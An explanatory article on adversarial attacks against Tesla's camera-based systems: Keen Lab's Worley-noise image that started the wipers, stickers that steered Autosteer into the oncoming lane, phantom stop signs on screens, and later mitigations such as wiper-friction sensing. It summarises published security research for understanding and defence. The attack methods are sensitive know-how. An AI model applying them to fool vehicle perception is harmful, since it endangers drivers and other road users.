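Accounts of the test differ on what was on the screen. Electrek wrote that Keen Lab had shown the camera "images of water", while Morgulis and colleagues describe the picture as noise. Both descriptions are defensible because the picture was Worley noise, an abstract pattern that programmers use to imitate water, among other things.

Whether the picture counts as an adversarial example depends first on the definition. Many researchers use the term only for a slightly altered copy of an input that the network handles correctly, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. The digital attack fits this definition, but the picture on the television does not, since anyone standing near the car could see it.

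Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue for the broader definition, which covers any input designed to cause an error, because they could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change. They sort attacks by what the attacker is free to do, from indistinguishable changes to unconstrained inputs. A pattern shown on a television in front of a parked car is an unconstrained input. The same pattern on a taxi's advertising screen might count as a "non-suspicious input", their term for one that looks ordinary to people but doesn't have to resemble a particular original.

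The broad definition fits the purpose of the wipers better. The rain classifier is meant to detect water on the glass, so a high score for a dry windshield is a mistake even if the screen shows a perfect photograph of rain. Spraying the windshield with a hose would also start the wipers, but the classifier would be correct because the glass would be wet.

The pattern's resemblance to water still affects how surprising the mistake is. If a photograph of raindrops would have worked equally well, the network had failed to distinguish water on the glass from an image of water beyond it, and the attack was much like holding up a photograph to a face-recognition lock. If only the optimized pattern worked, the error was more like a network classifying an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. In either case, a person looking at the camera's frame would see a patterned screen and have no reason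 to think the windshield was wet.

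## What the attack meant for safety, and what changed afterwards

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply with its own summary of the research. Tesla said the researchers had placed a television directly in front of the windshield, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", and that the wiper result was not a safety or security issue. It added that the owner's manual described the Auto setting as a beta feature and that drivers could choose manual wiping at any time. The point about safety is the strongest, while the one about manual control became less accurate over the next few years.

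### Screens beside the road

Hardly any driver will encounter a television in front of the windshield. The roadside and taxi screens that Keen Lab suggested would be less unusual, but it did not report testing the wipers with either, and the attack would be harder from a distance because the screen would fill less of the camera's frame. By the same rough method as in the television example, a taxi screen one metre wide and 30 centimetres high, five metres from the camera, would cover about 122 columns and 37 rows. That is less than 0.4% of the frame, compared with 2.7% for the television at three metres. Keen Lab's results don't show whether such a small image could raise the rain score enough to trigger the wipers.

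A screen on a road has fooled another Tesla function, Autopilot. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, used a 42-inch television in place of a digital billboard because they did not want to hack a real one. They played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign inserted for half a second. When a Tesla Model X drove toward the screen on Autopilot, it stopped in the middle of the road.

The demonstration followed *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), which reported tests of the Model X and the Mobileye 630, another driver-assistance system. Both systems mistook briefly displayed flat images for real objects. The Model X hardware versions tested included 2.5, the version in Keen Lab's car. The researchers considered both hacked billboards and projectors. A projector would let an attacker put a false object on a road that has no screen.

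Using a television does not by itself make a test unrealistic. But the stop-sign result is weak evidence that a billboard could start the wipers. A stop sign normally fills only a small part of the camera's view, so a network that detects signs has to respond to small ones, whereas the rain classifier classifies the whole frame.

### The cost of a needless wipe

Tesla had a stronger case on safety. *Wiper Friction Estimation for Autowiper Performance Improvement* (2026), the patent application behind Tesla's latest change to the wipers, lists the harms of wiping dry glass. The noise can annoy or distract the driver, the blades wear out sooner, and they can smear dirt across the driver's view. These harms are real, but they leave the driver in control of the car.

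Wipers that stay off in heavy rain would be more dangerous than wipers that start on dry glass. Keen Lab tried only to make them start on dry glass, so its results do not show whether an image could also keep them off in rain. If one could, the driver would still see the rain and could turn the wipers on by hand.

Whether the attack is a security issue doesn't depend on how much harm it does. It lets someone other than the owner operate part of the car without touching it, which most people would call a security problem, if a small one. Tesla decides what counts as a security issue by how the attack is carried out. Its spokesperson told The Register (*You could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into traffic with a few stickers*, 2019) that the wiper and lane results both depended on someone artificially altering the car's surroundings. Six years later, Tesla told another group of researchers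 that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws.

This rule fails to distinguish a needless wipe from a car in the wrong lane. In the lane tests, Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a lane line from Autopilot. Strong digital noise made the line disappear from the network's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches on a real road also hid the line, but even the smallest that worked were so conspicuous that Keen Lab thought a driver would notice them. The lab concluded that lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack, perhaps because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

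Creating a false lane took only three tiny squares painted into a camera image, which led the network to report a lane with high confidence. Keen Lab then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and a car using Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping function, followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic. Training a network to recognize worn lines from a few remaining fragments may also make it more likely to mistake a few stickers for a line. Rain detection has a similar trade-off, since wipers that respond more readily to light mist should also take less false evidence to start.

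### The beta label and manual control

When the automatic wipers first came out, drivers had to turn on a setting called "Autowipers (Beta)", according to the release notes that Electrek quoted, so anyone who used the feature had seen the label. Tesla still uses the label more than eight years later. Its *Wipers and Washers*, the manual page for the generation of Model S that Keen Lab tested, describes Auto as "currently in BETA" and recommends manual operation to drivers who are uncertain about it. Tesla gives the same advice in the current Model X manual and in the Model 3 manual. The label warns drivers that the wipers will sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't make an adversarial image less effective.

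Tesla's remark that customers could use the manual setting "at any time" may have been correct in March 2019. Levin reported in January 2024 that Autopilot had "historically" worked only with the wipers on Auto, but gave no starting date. The earliest dated accounts are from 2022, and they disagree. According to Tesla Info's *Tesla Software Release 2022.24.14*, engaging Autopilot switched the automatic wipers on, but the driver could then switch them off until Autopilot was next engaged. In *All the undocumented changes found in Tesla update 2022.28.2*, sg1979, a Model 3 owner in Britain, reported being unable to take the wipers off Auto.

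Not a Tesla App's *Tesla's Holiday Update* may partly reconcile these accounts. Before software release 2023.44.30, in December 2023, drivers using Autopilot could change the interval between wipes but could not turn the wipers off. For some of 2022 and 2023, then, at least some drivers whose wipers ran on dry glass had to tolerate this or stop using Autopilot. In 2023, Teslarati reported that a driver had shared a video of a Tesla wiping its windshield on a clear day and asked Elon Musk to let owners cancel the wipers during Autopilot. Musk apologized for how poorly the feature worked.

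Drivers can now change the setting, but engaging assisted driving switches the wipers back to Auto every time. CleanTechnica's editor, who had given up on the automatic wipers, wrote in *The Problem With Tesla’s NON-Automatic Windshield Wipers* (2026) that this had confused him a couple of times. Because of this reset, a driver who avoids Auto can still be exposed to an adversarial image while the car follows traffic, when a taxi's screen might be in view.

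### The security fixes

The fixes Tesla mentioned in its reply were for another part of the research, in which Keen Lab broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main weakness that made this possible before Keen Lab reported it.

Some coverage was unclear about which flaws Tesla had fixed. The Register said in a subheading that Musk had praised the researchers and fixed "bugs", but its article said it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws. Bloomberg (2019) and MIT Technology Review both described the fix as applying only to the steering attack. Musk's tweet called the research solid work but did not mention a specific finding, so it is not evidence that Tesla considered the wiper result a fault it needed to fix.

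The fixes may still have made the wiper attack harder to develop. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla's release 2018.24 closed the vulnerability that gave full access to the Autopilot computer. An attacker would then have more trouble finding a new image but could still use one that already works.

### Attacks on other commercial cars

Keen Lab tested one car, but later research gives some idea of how far such a result applies to other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They list five possible models, including the Tesla Model 3, but do not say which one they left out. They put stickers with computed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to hide the signs from the cars, then drove the cars past them at 5 mph on the roof of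 a parking structure.

Wang and colleagues used three published attack methods and computed each on two openly available networks. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, including one that recognized both. That made five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of method, network and pair. They ran each combination three times. The cars recognized every unaltered sign. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one research network to another.

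Both successful attacks fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition, but that car read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. One of the successful methods had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, while the method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Published success rates were therefore a poor guide to which commercial product an attack would fool.

Part of the explanation may lie outside the networks, in how the cars store signs. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for as little as one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. A false sign therefore has to fool such a car only once, whereas an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign.

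Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance will hide it all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign that the car detects only 10% of the time at each chance will be detected at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Keen Lab's lane tests suggest the same thing, although the lab didn't trace the difference to memory. The wiper attack also creates a false detection, so it may succeed more often than the 6.67% success rate for hiding signs suggests. That depends largely on whether the wiper software acts on a single high rain score or requires several, which Keen Lab does not report.

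Wang and colleagues computed their stickers on other networks and hoped they would also work on their targets, while Keen Lab optimized its picture on the car it attacked. Wang and colleagues' low success rate is therefore a reason to doubt that Keen Lab's picture would fool another manufacturer's rain detector, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the picture would fool a second Tesla with the same camera and software.

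Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, studied a hazard that needs no attacker. They used seven driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, to film cars with flashing emergency lights. In the Tesla test, the lights on a white Honda Civic were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. The researchers ran four openly available object detectors on the footage. The detectors' confidence in identifying the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but with the lights on, three of them fell below 0.4 in some frames. In one pair of images, one detector's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The problem occurred mainly in the dark.

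Feldman and colleagues did not have access to Tesla's own detectors, which they warn might behave differently. Their experiment shows that a Tesla camera can record images that confuse common networks, whereas Keen Lab made the network inside the car fail. Tesla replied to Feldman and colleagues that altered surroundings were outside its bug bounty program. But police cars with flashing lights are an ordinary part of traffic, so the reply does not cover failures they cause by accident.

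### A larger network and more cameras

In November 2019, eight months after Keen Lab's report, Tesla released "Deep Rain", the network that replaced the original rain classifier (Electrek, *Tesla releases auto wiper update trained by new deep neural net*). According to Tesla's release notes, it made the wipers more likely to start in light rain and quicker to respond when the rain changed. It looked for drops on the windshield and for "additional weather cues". Tesla would also record drivers' manual adjustments for further training.

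The new network could have made the attack harder or easier. Keen Lab had fitted its picture to the old network, so that picture may well have stopped working. Weather cues could also make the attack harder if, for example, the network treated a bright sky as evidence against rain. But a network that starts the wipers more readily in light rain might be easier to fool with a new picture.

In May 2023, Musk said that the network would soon use several cameras instead of one, as Levin reported. Teslarati's *Tesla’s troublesome Auto Wipers get a major upgrade* describes the resulting update, "Autowiper v4", as using video from multiple cameras. A picture would then have to look like rain from more than one position and across several frames. This should make an attack harder, but perhaps not much harder for a parked car with a large screen directly ahead, because all the forward-facing cameras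 might see the screen, and it would stay in the same place from frame to frame, as a drop on the glass does.

Ordinary false alarms continued. Levin reported that smudges and street lights still confused the wipers in January 2024, and Electrek (2024) wrote the following month that they often started without rain or snow. A Tesla engineer promised another update "soon".

### Measuring the friction of the blade

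The next major change added wiper friction as evidence alongside the camera images. The patent application for the method, US 20260097742 A1, was published on 9 April 2026. The next day, Tesla engineer Yun-Ta Tsai said that the company had put the method into its whole fleet, according to Tesla North's *Tesla “Solves” Auto Wipers* (2026). Teslarati reported that it needed no new hardware.

Water lubricates the glass, so a wiper blade usually moves more easily over a wet windshield than over a dry one. *Wiper Friction Estimation for Autowiper Performance Improvement* gives a difference of more than a factor of three. The car does not measure the friction directly. It measures the electrical power going into the wiper motor and subtracts everything that the power does apart from rubbing the blade against the glass:

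P_blade ≈ V·I − P_motor − P_linkage − P_drag − ΔE/Δt

V and I are the voltage and current, and their product is the power supplied. The next three terms are the power lost in the motor, in the linkage between motor and blade, and to air resistance, which the software can adjust for the car's speed. ΔE/Δt is the rate at which the blade gains kinetic and potential energy. The remainder is the power lost to friction between blade and glass.

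As an invented example, suppose the motor draws 4 amps at 12 volts, or 48 watts. If 18 watts are lost in the motor, 4 in the linkage and 2 to air resistance, the remaining 24 go into friction. On wet glass, the motor might draw only 32 watts. With the same losses, 8 watts would go into friction, a third as much.

The calculation works best in the middle of a sweep, where the blade moves fast and at a nearly constant speed. Near the ends, the motor uses much of its power to speed the blade up, so the friction is hard to measure. The software therefore averages the result over a central window, about two-thirds of the sweep in one version. It can compare this average with fixed thresholds for wet and dry glass, or it can adapt to changing conditions by using the car's long-term average from times when the windshield was very probably wet.

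Claim 17 of the application, the most relevant to Keen Lab's attack, covers sending the friction result to the computer that drives the car, to "reinforce detected wet conditions or suppress false wet conditions". If the cameras indicate rain but the blade drags as it would on dry glass, the software can discard the cameras' result. A picture on a television cannot change the friction of the blade, so an attacker using one would control only the camera input.

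Judging from how the method works, however, friction sensing probably could not prevent the first false wipe, because there is no friction to measure until the blade moves. After one dry sweep, the software could stop the wipers, which would remove most of the nuisance in a case like Keen Lab's, where the wipers ran very fast. But it could not ignore the cameras for long, because real rain might begin. If the false image stayed in view, the car might have to wipe again now and then.

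A second kind of sensor also helps only if the software gives it enough weight. The Model X that stopped for a stop sign in an advertisement had depth sensors as well as cameras. Nassi and colleagues point out that the sign had no depth, yet the car treated it as real. The patent application allows friction to overrule a false detection of water, but it does not specify how strong the evidence has to be. The software in Tesla's cars also may not follow all of the application.

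Owners were still complaining after the update. In May 2026, CleanTechnica described wipers that failed to start in significant rain and then kept wiping dry glass. The article does not mention friction sensing or give software versions, and its author had largely stopped using Auto, so it is weak evidence about the new method.

Tesla's stated reasons for these changes do not mention Keen Lab or deliberate deception. The 2019 release notes are about light and changing rain, and Musk's apology in 2023 followed a complaint about ordinary driving. The patent application discusses false activations, noise and worn blades. It attributes the shortcomings of existing systems mainly to their reliance on infrared and other rain sensors, a kind of part Tesla had dropped years earlier. Friction sensing seems meant to reduce everyday false activations, but it would also limit an attack with a picture.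 Repeating the television test on an updated car could show by how much.
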